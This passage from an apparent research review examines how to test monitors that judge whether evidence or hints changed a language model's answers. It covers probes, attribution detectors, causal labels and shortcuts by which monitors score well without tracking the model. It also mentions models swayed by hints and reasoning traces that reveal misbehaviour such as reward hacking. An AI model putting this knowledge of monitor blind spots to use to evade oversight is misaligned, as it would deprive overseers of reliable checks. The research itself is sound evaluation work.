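Raw scores could be badly misleading. One monitor compared each account with the description by converting both into another model's internal activity. It scored 44.5%, worse than guessing, but its shuffled score was 32.3%, so the description had helped and the gain was 18%. When Denamganaï reworded the true accounts, the monitor's score rose to 72.1%, but its shuffled score also rose, to 69.9%, and the remaining gain of 7% was not statistically significant.

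Shuffling does not catch every monitor that scores well by solving the task itself. Denamganaï also tested whether monitors could tell if a hint had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. In half of the cases, the hint had moved the model to a wrong option. In the other half, the hint pointed to the answer the model had already given without it, which was usually correct. A monitor that knew the correct answers could therefore do well by saying the hint caused the answer whenever the hint was wrong. On one set of questions, this rule scored 82% without using any information about the model.

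If the tester swaps in a transcript from another case, the question changes too, so the rule no longer works and the shuffled score falls. The rule's score of 57% over all the questions then looks like a real gain. Denamganaï removed the advantage by scoring only cases in which the hint was wrong and giving equal weight to those where it had changed the answer and those where it had not. The rule then scored exactly 50%.

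A monitor that read only the question and the hint still had a gain of 17% on these cases for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 4% for Gemma-3-12B. Denamganaï suggests that the monitor was predicting how readily the model would agree with each hint. A tester can check for this by keeping the question and the hint and replacing only the model's reasoning or the description of its internal activity. Any score that remains after this change did not come from the run the monitor was supposed to judge.

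## Monitors that read a model's internal activity

When a model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that agrees, its text is the same whether the answer came from the document or from its training. The model's internal activity might still differ between the two cases. White-box monitors try to detect this difference by reading the numbers the model computes as it works, as well as the text it writes.

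A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a hidden state, which is a list of thousands of numbers. Attention heads update a token's hidden state with information from earlier tokens. Feed-forward networks update it without drawing on other tokens, and researchers think they store much of what the model learned in training. White-box monitors mostly rely on the following measurements:

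- A *probe* multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and uses the total to predict a label.
- *Attention-based attribution* records which parts of the input the attention heads drew on most as the model processed the answer.
- A *paired comparison* runs the model with and without the evidence and measures how far the hidden states moved.

None of these measurements can establish whether the evidence changed the answer, because evidence can alter a model's hidden states without changing its answer, even in a paired comparison. Testers therefore have to check the monitor against labels from another source, and their choice of label determines what a good score means. Most studies report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an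 AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1.

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trains probes to predict whether the documents in the input are sufficient to answer a question, insufficient or contradictory. Like a normative label, this label describes the evidence and is the same for every model. A high score shows that the hidden states contain information about the state of the evidence, but a model's hidden states can encode a contradiction even when it answers as if there were none. The paper also reports that changing the hidden states at the best layer changed the model's behaviour. This suggests that the model can use the information, but not that it did so in a particular answer.

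A probe can therefore act as a task-solver without being given the chart, because the hidden states carry the chart's contents. A probe that detects a penicillin allergy might flag every allergic patient, including those whose allergy the model ignored.

### Detectors of unsupported answers

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, built a detector from two scores, one for the model's use of the retrieved document and one for its use of memory. To compute the context score for each new token, they take the 10% of the document's tokens that an attention head weights most heavily and average their final hidden states. The score is the similarity between this average and the new token's own final hidden state. For the memory score, they convert the hidden state into word probabilities before and after a feed-forward network, and measure how much the network changed them. Then:

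hallucination score = α × (sum of memory scores) − β × (sum of context scores)

The sums run over selected layers and heads, and α and β are positive weights fitted to predict hallucinations.

Sun and colleagues tested the detector on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which human annotators marked statements that the source documents contradict or don't support. The better of two versions reached AUCs of 0.75, 0.82 and 0.75 on responses from Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. The best rival methods reached 0.73, 0.81 and 0.71.

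These labels show whether a document supports an answer, but not whether it helped produce that answer. A document can also affect an answer that it doesn't support.

| Case | Does the source support the answer? | Does removing the source change the answer (C)? |
|---|---|---|
| The chart gives a kidney function of 52, and the model reports 52 | yes | yes |
| A document names Berlin, which the model would have named anyway | yes | no |
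| The chart gives 52, and the model misreads it as 25 | no | yes |
| The chart mentions no allergy, and the model invents one out of habit | no | no |

Scored against RAGTruth's labels, a detector that flagged exactly the answers on which the source had no effect would raise a false alarm on the Berlin answer and miss the misread kidney figure. ReDeEP's results show that its scores help to find unsupported statements, but they do not establish whether the scores measure use of the document. The context score compares the document's most heavily weighted words with the model's output, so it may partly measure whether the two agree in meaning, which is close to what the annotators judged.

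One of Sun and colleagues' comparisons strengthens this doubt. When the model already knew the correct answer, the context scores were higher and the memory scores lower than in hallucinated responses. Yet these are the answers the model could most easily have given without the document. The model may still have taken them from the document, or the scores may fail to measure recall. Support labels can't distinguish these explanations, because the document supports the answer in both cases.

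The researchers also intervened on the model, adding noise to the attention of heads that tend to copy text and amplifying the feed-forward networks they associated with memory. Both changes affected the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes elsewhere in the model. This is causal evidence that those components matter, but it doesn't establish whether any single answer was read or recalled. *SEReDeEP* (2025), a successor, nonetheless attributes hallucinations to copying heads using too little outside knowledge and to overreliance on memory.

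Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, measures dependence more directly. A model called the scorer reads a finished answer with the retrieved documents and again without them. For each sentence, the method calculates

gap = average of [log probability of each token with the documents − log probability without them]

If removing the documents halves the probability of every token, the gap is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The detector flags sentences with a small gap. The detector needs only the scorer's output probabilities, so it also works on answers from a model whose internals the tester cannot access.

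Removing the documents is a real intervention, but on the scorer, and none of Bouke's six scorers had written the answers. He accepts that the dependence he measures may differ from the original model's use of a passage. Against RAGTruth's support labels, the gap had an AUC of 0.717 to 0.745. On a benchmark of short factual questions, which a scorer can often answer from memory, its AUC was only 0.603. When two passages support a sentence, its score may also change little if Bouke removes only one of them, as with the two allergy notes.

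The most accurate methods in his comparison were a language model acting as a judge, which reached 0.853 on RAGTruth, and a trained fact-checker that read each sentence against the full source, which reached 0.831. Neither measured dependence, but the labels record support, so it is unsurprising that they did best. To learn which method best detects whether a document changed an answer, a tester would have to run the comparison again with causal labels.

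### Hidden states with and without the document

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) look for signs of memory in a paired comparison, a method they call Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM). The name comes from a psychological theory about how people distinguish what they perceived from what they imagined.

The researchers run a model with and without a passage and record the hidden state at the last token each time. At a given layer, let h₁ be the hidden state with the passage and h₀ the one without it. They reduce the shift between them to a single number:

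s = (h₁ − h₀) · v

Here v is the direction along which the shifts varied most in a calibration set of 100 passages. If each hidden state had only two numbers and v were (0.6, 0.8), a shift of (3, 4) would give s = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A shift of (4, −3), which is just as long but at right angles to v, would give 0. Each model yields between 10 and 23 values of s, one for each selected layer, and a simple classifier combines them. Adding measurements of the model's output barely changed the results.

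The classifier predicts whether the passage was in the model's training data. The main test used 250 short Wikipedia passages. Some came from before late March 2017 and so were probably in the training data, and the rest came from after January 2018. Across nine models, CRM had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the best baseline that used the probability of the passage's text.

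Those baselines had no access to the paired runs. Other methods that read the models' internals scored much closer to CRM. CRM averaged 0.836 over the nine models, compared with 0.818 for a method based on attention and 0.859 for one that converts hidden states into word probabilities. The results are good evidence that a model's internal activity differs between the two groups of passages, but weaker evidence for CRM's way of measuring that difference.

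On a control dataset called MIMIR, CRM's AUC was 0.48 to 0.55, no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to MIMIR's two groups coming from different sources. This isn't fully convincing, because a difference between sources normally makes groups easier to tell apart, and CRM scored 0.84 to 0.97 on a collection of books that the researchers also describe as split by domain. Another possible explanation is that the main result depends partly on the age of the Wikipedia passages, since one group is entirely older than the other. Matching the passages by topic changed the AUC by less than 0.06, but would not remove a difference in age.

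Whatever explains the failure, training exposure is different from both N and C. A model can still read a passage from its input when it has seen that passage in training, and a new passage can prompt it to recall something similar. Yu and colleagues make both points and say that CRM does not certify which source an individual answer used, but they call the signal a necessary first step towards a monitor that could.

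They also added noise to blocks of layers to see which ones carried the signal. Adding it to the earliest layers lowered the AUC by 0.26 to 0.41. Because they measured the effect on the classifier's score, the experiment shows where information about training exposure lies but not what caused the model's answers.

The researchers say the next step needs cases in which the experimenter controls whether the model uses the passage or its memory. Altering a number in a passage, as Abbas and colleagues did, would come closer to this than using a training date, because it shows which source the model follows when the two conflict. Both studies included Qwen2.5-7B, so a tester could apply CRM's measurements to claims already labeled by which source the model followed.

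### Three tools tested on causal labels

Karvonen and colleagues did use causal labels. Their CHIVE system had already established, by editing prompts and sampling new responses, whether each of 1,294 edits changed the behaviour of Gemma-3-27B. They gave a second model, the predictor, the original conversation and a description of the edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would make a difference. The predictor worked either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to one of these tools:

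- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes the activity at chosen tokens in English.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state into separate features, each with a short description.

The table gives the AUC for each combination.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
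|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved Gemini's predictions over using the transcript alone, and two made them clearly worse. The same was true for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls or reading more tokens didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings.

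The tools usually described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues searched the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for explicit statements that one caused the other, and found them for only three (0.6%) of the 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. At least one weaker hint appeared for 47% of these claims, but also for 30% of the claims where the edit had no effect. Adding the hints to the transcript-based prediction raised its AUC by only 0.001.

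In one case the descriptions pointed to memory when the cause was in the prompt. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma called a tool with the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool, and changing the default stopped the behaviour. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the descriptions mentioned famous streamers. The predictor concluded that Gemma had recalled the name, and lowered its probability that the default mattered from 0.56 to 0.32. In another case the descriptions helped by revealing that a mistaken explanation of some code came from a memorized association rather than the surrounding text.

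Errors like the one over "xqc" were part of a pattern in which the tools moved the predictor towards "no effect" more often than away from it. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy alone would not have shown either.

Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that intervene on the model, such as steering (pushing its hidden states in a chosen direction) and activation patching (copying hidden states from one run into another). The labels came from changing the input and observing the result. A predictor that could change the prompt could repeat that experiment, and one that could change the hidden states could approximate it. The restriction keeps the test fair, but it leaves the highest score a read-only tool could reach unknown,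 since some effects may be impossible to predict without an experiment.

The same kinds of tools did help in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to have an unusual habit, such as keeping a secret word, and an investigator had to discover it. Karvonen and colleagues think such training leaves traces that stand out because nothing in the prompt explains them. An investigator can look for concepts that are active inside the model but absent from the conversation, and the secret word is often among them. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt. The same is true for a monitor of evidence use, which would find "penicillin allergy" active inside a model that had just read the chart whether or not the allergy decided the prescription.

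The tools may have failed because the hidden states don't contain the causal relationship, in which case a monitor would need to trace the model's computations or examine its weights. Or the hidden states may contain it in a form that these tools don't extract, in which case better tools or better use of the current ones could work.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether models have useful access to their own internal states. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits, each on data about itself and on the same amount of data about the other. A model that could draw on its own internal state should predict itself better than the other model does after identical training, but neither did. Earlier researchers had found this advantage with the same two models in tests that used hints, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ.

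### A probe that a text classifier could match

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested both reading a model's internal activity and intervening on it. In their first case study, DeepSeek-14B analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The researchers fed the written analysis back into the model, recorded its hidden states, and trained probes to detect whether the analysis contained certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. They produced the labels by applying a set of rules to the text.

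The probes had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.98. Classifiers that saw only the words of the same passages did about as well, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The probes' advantage over the text classifiers was also no larger when the model reread its own analysis than when it read another model's. The probes may have detected only what the model was reading. A high AUC here supports the claim that the hidden states encode the text, which is much weaker than claiming that the written steps produced the verdict.

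Li and colleagues tested whether the direction that a probe used to detect the vulnerability step had a causal role. They replaced each hidden state's component along that direction with its average value, so that it no longer varied from case to case. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions (p = 0.051). The intervention also removed the step from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained it (p = 0.034). Repeating the runs without an intervention gave identical texts, so random variation between runs can't explain the changes.

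This is some evidence that the direction influences the model's verdicts. However, the researchers' program could read both verdicts in only 36 of the 59 pairs, so it could not count a change in the other 23. If the random directions left a different number of readable pairs, the counts aren't quite comparable. The contrast also differs from the one in C, because the researchers altered part of the model's internal activity and left the code unchanged, whereas a causal label for evidence would require them to change the code.

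They also tested a panel of three language models that judged whether each analysis was correct. The panel was given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, but it chose the right one of three grades for only 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses. Always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case the panel accepted the false claim that null characters in a piece of text could cause an overflow, although all the functions involved stop at the same null character. Two human experts agreed with each other far more often than the panel agreed with either. The labels here record whether each analysis was correct, so the panel's failure is not evidence that the written reasoning misrepresents how the model reached its verdict.

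### A hint monitor that needed only the answer

In the second case study, the same model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. In 48 cases, it answered correctly without the note and switched to the professor's option with it. These labels are causal because they record whether the note changed the answer. The monitor, GPT-5.4, was given the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the answer key. It was right on all 22 test cases, 11 where the answer had changed and 11 where it had not.

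A rule that used only the final answer also classified all 22 cases correctly, because every changed case ended in the professor's wrong option and every unchanged case ended in the correct one. The monitor's perfect score therefore doesn't show that it learned anything from the reasoning. A better test would include cases in which the model chooses the professor's option even without the note, as in Denamganaï's corrected comparison of wrong hints.

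Li and colleagues also tried to find where the note acted inside the model. They copied hidden states from the run without the note into the run with it, and measured how much of the correct answer's lead over the professor's option returned:

restoration = (lead after copying − lead with the note) / (lead without the note − lead with the note)

A value of 1 means copying fully undid the note's effect. If the researchers had found a specific site for that effect, restoration should have been higher in the changed cases than in the unchanged ones. Only one of seven tests, a search over layers and tokens, found such a difference, and it disappeared when they checked the chosen sites on other cases. The influence may be spread across the model, or these methods may be unable to isolate it. The note still changed the answers, so failing to locate a mechanism is not evidence for C = 0.

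### Images, video and audio

Recent studies have mostly tested multimodal attribution methods against support labels. In *MULTATTNATTRIB*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) use attention to find the passage or picture in a long document that an answer rests on. To choose the attention heads, they replaced the known evidence in 90 examples with material from other documents and measured how far each head's attention to it fell. They kept the eight heads that responded best. For a new document, the method cites the text and images that receive the most attention from these heads.

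The intervention replaced the evidence, but the measured outcome was the model's attention, not its answer. The labels come from a benchmark of 2,285 questions with answers and sources. An AI model wrote each question and answer from a selected piece of evidence, which then became the correct source. Human reviewers checked 689 items and judged that the source supported the answer in 91.9% of them. The method's scores therefore measure how well it finds supporting evidence. The method also receives the answer as input, so the attention patterns it uses show how a model processes an answer that another model wrote.

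In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to cite the exact seconds of a video or audio recording that support each statement. They examined only the models' output. Human annotators judged whether the cited segments were sufficient to establish the statement and whether each one was necessary. A segment was necessary if the statement would lack support without it, even if the model might have made the same statement anyway. On one set of videos, Gemini-3-Pro answered 86% of the questions correctly but scored only 24.8 out of 100 for citation quality.

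Edited images could supply causal labels for these methods. When Zhou and colleagues edited images, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg, Qwen2.5-VL-3B usually kept its original count. A method that attributed the model's correct answers on the original images to the legs, or to whatever else the question asked about, would get full marks for finding the evidence that supports those answers. But changing the visible number in these edits seldom changed the model's answer.

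## Which label to score a monitor against

The right label depends on what someone will do with the monitor's verdict. The table sorts the common uses, using the allergy note as an example.

| What the monitor is for | What it has to find out | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining an answer | Did the note change the drug the assistant named? | C |
| Auditing a citation | Did the cited source change the statement attached to it? | C, with a support label |
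| Predicting behaviour when a source changes | Would the assistant name another drug if someone corrected the note? | C for that correction |
| Judging whether the evidence warrants an answer | Should the note change the choice of drug? | N, with the correct answer |
| Catching neglected evidence or undue influence | Did the assistant respond to the note as it should have? | N and C |

Suppose the hospital has two monitors that never make a mistake. The effect monitor reports whether a piece of evidence changed the assistant's answer, and the relevance monitor reports whether it should have.

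The assistant that recommends clindamycin for every patient with strep throat will also recommend it for a patient with a severe penicillin allergy. Suppose a doctor sees this and asks whether the allergy note was the reason. The effect monitor correctly reports that it was not. The relevance monitor flags the note because it should change the answer. A doctor who took that flag as an explanation would wrongly believe that the assistant had used the note.

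A week later, a nurse learns that the allergy entry belongs to another patient and deletes it. The effect monitor's verdict predicts that the assistant will keep naming clindamycin, and it does. The relevance monitor's verdict suggests a switch to amoxicillin. If the hospital can run the assistant on the corrected chart, it doesn't need a monitor for this, as Karvonen and colleagues say of their own prediction tests. A monitor is useful when there are too many possible changes to try, or when the hospital has saved answers but no access to the model that produced them.

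Suppose the input includes the UCSF treatment table and the assistant cites it for clindamycin. An auditor can put a different drug in the table and see whether the answer changes to match. The relevance monitor can't show whether the assistant copied the drug or recalled it. N is 0 in both cases, because a reasoner who knows the guidelines would name clindamycin with or without the table. A support label is enough for a reader who only wants to check the statement, but an auditor who wants to know whether the assistant will update its answer when UCSF revises the table needs C.

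The relevance monitor is most useful when the assistant ignores the note and names amoxicillin. A pharmacist reviewing the order wants to know whether anything in the chart rules that drug out, and the relevance monitor flags the allergy. The effect monitor reports that the note had no effect, as it does for the name of the patient's insurer. The pharmacist also needs the correct answer, because N does not specify which drug should replace amoxicillin.

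To catch neglect or undue influence, the hospital has to compare the two verdicts and raise an alarm when they disagree. The assistant that always names clindamycin sets off this alarm for the allergic patient even though the drug is right. The hospital may therefore want to sort alarms by whether the answer is correct, and deal first with the patients who are about to get the wrong drug.

A mistake by either monitor can make the alarm wrong. If each monitor is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the alarm is right when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 of cases. Among 1,000 cases with 200 discordant ones, it would catch 164 and raise 144 false alarms. With only 20 discordant cases, it would catch about 16 and raise about 176 false alarms. The tester should therefore score the alarm itself, because good scores for each monitor on separate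 tests don't guarantee a usable alarm.

Whether 176 false alarms are tolerable depends on how much trouble each one causes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a monitor with many false positives can still be useful when having the model try again takes few resources.

### Is it enough to check what the model does?

Guan and colleagues argue that establishing the faithfulness of a chain of thought, meaning whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, "is not necessary for most practical purposes". They think a monitor should be judged by whether it can identify a particular property of the model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. They add that faithfulness isn't sufficient either, giving the example of a model that writes out its reasoning faithfully in French for a monitor that doesn't understand French.

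Korbak and colleagues take a similar view. They accept that written reasoning is an incomplete record, but think it can still add a valuable layer of safety. When models misbehave, their reasoning often contains explicit signs of it, such as the phrase "Let's hack", and a monitor can act on these without a theory of how the model works internally. According to Li and colleagues, Scott Emmons and others hold much the same view, that monitorability matters more than faithfulness for watching a model in use.

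The argument is strong in the hospital example. A program that checks every prescription against the patient's allergy list will stop amoxicillin from reaching an allergic patient, whatever led the assistant to choose it. The program needs the chart, the answer and the guidelines, and C would add nothing to the decision to block the order.

The usual reply is that a model that is right from memory will be wrong when the facts change. Suppose UCSF replaces clindamycin with another drug and the hospital puts the new table in the input. An assistant that reads the table will name the new drug, while one that relies on memory will still name clindamycin, even though both gave the same answer before the revision. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B sometimes kept an old number in this way after the passages had changed. A tester could have found out which kind of assistant the hospital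 had by altering the table before the revision.

Checking the answer works as long as someone can judge it in time and has current knowledge, as with an allergy list or a fixed rule. A diagnosis that takes months to confirm can't be judged in time. A monitor that learned medicine from the same old guidelines as the assistant would approve the outdated drug. In such cases, C can give a warning that the answers alone can't.

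The reply has limits too, because C = 0 is not a fault in itself. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that received a wrong result from a calculator. The problem was simple enough that the model could have worked out the answer while reading it, and it gave the correct answer without mentioning the discrepancy. If every answer had to depend on the tool, the model would have answered incorrectly. A user might still want to know that the calculator is broken. Also, C = 1 for one contrast does not guarantee C = 1 for another.

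C is itself a property of behaviour, so the dispute is narrower than it looks. In their own tests, Guan and colleagues ask monitors whether a hint or a section of a patient's record influenced the answer. Korbak and colleagues want researchers to measure whether altering a model's written reasoning changes its final output. Their argument shows that a monitor can be useful before anyone has proved that the written reasoning matches the computation, but the hospital still needs C if it wants to know what the assistant will do with a different chart.

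### Training a monitor and moving it to another model

Developers also use labels to train monitors, and training rewards whatever predicts the label. If the label is N, a monitor can score perfectly by learning pharmacology, without ever looking at the assistant. More examples of the same kind only make it better at the pharmacology task. With causal labels, a developer can include the same chart several times, with transcripts from some models that followed the note and others that ignored it, so that the monitor can't predict the label from the chart alone.

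Causal labels don't remove every shortcut. After training Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would affect its own behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues tested it on hints, which they had not targeted in training. The untrained model answered "yes" to almost everything. When users gave their opinion about a moral dispute, the trained model answered "yes" in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. On multiple-choice questions, the figures were 83% and 53%. On those questions, answers that the hint had not affected were more likely to be correct, so a predictor could score better by judging whether an answer was correct. Karvonen and colleagues think this probably helped Claude Opus 4.8, the outside model they used for comparison.

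A monitor trained on one model's causal labels may also learn patterns that don't hold for other models. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether removing a hint would change their answer, and what the new answer would be. The correct predictions for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B matched in only 53% of cases, so a monitor that had learned to predict Llama perfectly would be wrong about Qwen almost half the time.

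Yet labels from another model were useful for teaching a model to report on itself. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen entirely on Llama's labels, it described its own behaviour correctly 69% of the time, compared with 88% after training on its own labels. Its reports also matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's labels. During this training, they penalized Qwen for drifting from its original behaviour. When they trained it on its own original labels without this penalty, its reports matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

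Guo and colleagues suggest that developers may not need to keep regenerating labels during training, but testing still requires new ones. To measure the 69%, they had to run the trained model with and without the hints and make new causal labels.

The evidence on whether a monitor should share the model's weights is mixed. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.6-27B with an added "observer" role, which answers questions about what the model has done or will do. Some of its tests used causal labels, such as whether the model had shifted its ethical judgment towards the user's view. The observer had a mean AUC of 0.907. Two larger models from other families, trained on the same data about Qwen, scored 0.684 and 0.647.

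Lack of access to Qwen's weights can't fully explain that gap, because an outside monitor with no such training scored 0.828. The comparison also changes both the model and its access, and some models may be worse at the task. The two-way test by Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem and found no advantage for self-prediction.

Training the observer also altered the model it monitored. The labels described the original assistant, and the observer's AUC was slightly lower on the altered one, at 0.899. But asking the altered assistant directly about its behaviour worked much better than before, with the AUC rising from 0.776 to 0.892.

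Probes are harder to move, because the numbers in a hidden state mean different things in different models. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get round this with a fixed set of example inputs called anchors. They describe each new case by how far its internal activity points away from that of each anchor:

angle = arccos[(u · v) / (|u| |v|)]

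Here u is the model's activity on the new case and v is its activity on an anchor, each taken across all layers. The angle is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 90 degrees if they are unrelated. Every model processes the same anchors, so a probe trained on one model's angles can be applied to another model's angles without any labels from that second model.

On average, the moved probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over guessing, but the results varied by task. When the probes predicted the correct option in two-choice questions, the AUC hardly changed on a science test (0.994 to 0.992). On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it fell from 0.891 to 0.725, leaving 58% of the original advantage.

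The correct option, like N, is the same for every model. A probe moved to a new model could therefore keep its score by detecting the correct answer in that model's activity, without detecting which option the model would choose. Bakker and Louizos also trained probes to predict the option the model would choose, and these were almost perfect on the model they were trained on. That label is closer to C, but it describes the model's answer to one input rather than the difference between its answers to two.

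In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes moved between two small models worked reasonably well except on code and language data, where retraining them on the new model restored their performance. A hospital that changes its assistant can start with the old monitor but should test it against causal labels from the new assistant before relying on it.

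### A dataset with both labels

One dataset can serve every use in the first table if it stores the labels separately and records what each one depends on. An entry for the allergy case might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input and contrast | Full chart and question, with every mention of the allergy or with none |
| N | 1 |
| Background knowledge for N | The UCSF treatment table, with its date |
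| C | The assistant names a drug other than amoxicillin in 27 of 30 runs with the mentions and 2 of 30 without, an effect of 83 points |
| Conditions for C | Model version, exact prompt, temperature, date, 30 runs of each input |
| Control edit | Deleting the insurer's name changes the rate by 3 points |
| Correctness | With the mentions, 25 runs name clindamycin (correct), 2 cephalexin and 3 amoxicillin |

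The tester writes N and its background knowledge once, but records new values for each model for C, for the control, and for the correctness of the answers. If the assistant cites sources, the entry also needs a support label for each citation.

Storing both rates instead of just a "yes" lets later users choose their own threshold and shows how uncertain the label is. For a behaviour that occurs about half the time, the measured difference between the rates could be off by about 25 percentage points either way with 30 runs of each input, and by about 44 with 10 runs. CHIVE used only 10 runs of each input for its training data, where a few wrong labels do less harm.

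The tester should mark which cases came from a random sample of charts and which she added because they were discordant. Otherwise a later user may mistake the share of discordant cases in the dataset for the share in the hospital.

CHIVE gives some idea of what causal labels cost. Karvonen and colleagues paid about $1.90 per investigation for test data and $0.90 for training data, not counting running the model under study. Of the $1.90, $0.96 went on the experiments, $0.75 on having an AI model check the conclusions five times, and $0.20 on finding unusual behaviour to investigate. They think one check would probably have been enough. A run costing about $3,300 produced 1,294 usable claims about Gemma-3-27B after filtering, or roughly $2.55 per label.

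A hospital would avoid much of this expense because it already knows which line of the chart to delete. It would need 60 runs per chart, or 60,000 for 1,000 charts, plus the control runs. Testing agents that issue refunds or change records costs more because someone has to build a safe copy of the system for them to act in.

Normative labels will probably cost more at first. Two pharmacists who each spend five minutes on each of 1,000 charts need about 167 hours in total, plus time to settle their disagreements. But the hospital pays for that work only once per set of guidelines, whereas it has to keep paying for causal labels, which are cheaper.

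### Stating what a test supports

Even with both labels, a tester can measure one property and report another. Li and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly a quarter of papers on chain-of-thought reasoning treated the written reasoning as evidence that a model was interpretable. They propose that every claim about oversight come with a "licensing statement", a short note on which conclusions the evidence permits.

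The statement defines the property the claim is about and gives the models and cases the claim covers. It names the monitor, the baseline and what the tester examined, which might be internal activity, raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning or an explanation written for users. It also marks each link between the evidence and the claim as supported, unsupported or assumed. "Unsupported" means that a test failed to establish the link, which may still exist. The tester should say how to test each assumed link.

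A conclusion is licensed if every link it requires is marked supported, conditionally licensed if some are marked assumed and none unsupported, and not licensed if any is marked unsupported.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a university that audits a tutoring assistant, using their experiment on the professor's hint. The results support using the monitor to flag swayed answers on cases like those tested, but not showing students the written reasoning as a true account of how the assistant reached its answer. They support treating the final answer as based on that reasoning only conditionally, until someone edits the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. The statement also includes the finding that a rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor.

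The same method works for a claim about evidence use. Suppose the hospital wants to say that its monitor can tell whether the assistant's answer depended on the evidence in the chart. The monitor is the text-reading one that scored 92% against N and 80% against C on the invented set of 1,000 cases.

| Link | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| From the evidence to the assistant's answer | 30 runs of each chart with and without the evidence, plus a control edit | supported |
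| From the assistant's reasoning and answer to the monitor's verdict | 80% accuracy against C, no better than a monitor that sees only the prompt, and 20% on discordant cases | unsupported |
| From the version tested to the version in use | None yet; the hospital could rerun a sample of charts | assumed |

The claim is not licensed, because the monitor's verdicts don't track the assistant's behaviour well enough. A monitor that was right about C in 90% of cases of each kind would change the middle mark to "supported", and the claim would then be conditionally licensed until the hospital reran some charts on the current version.

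The text-reading monitor's 92% does support the claim that it can usually determine whether evidence in charts like these should change the answer. The hospital could use it to alert a pharmacist to an allergy note, but not to assure them that the assistant had taken the note into account.
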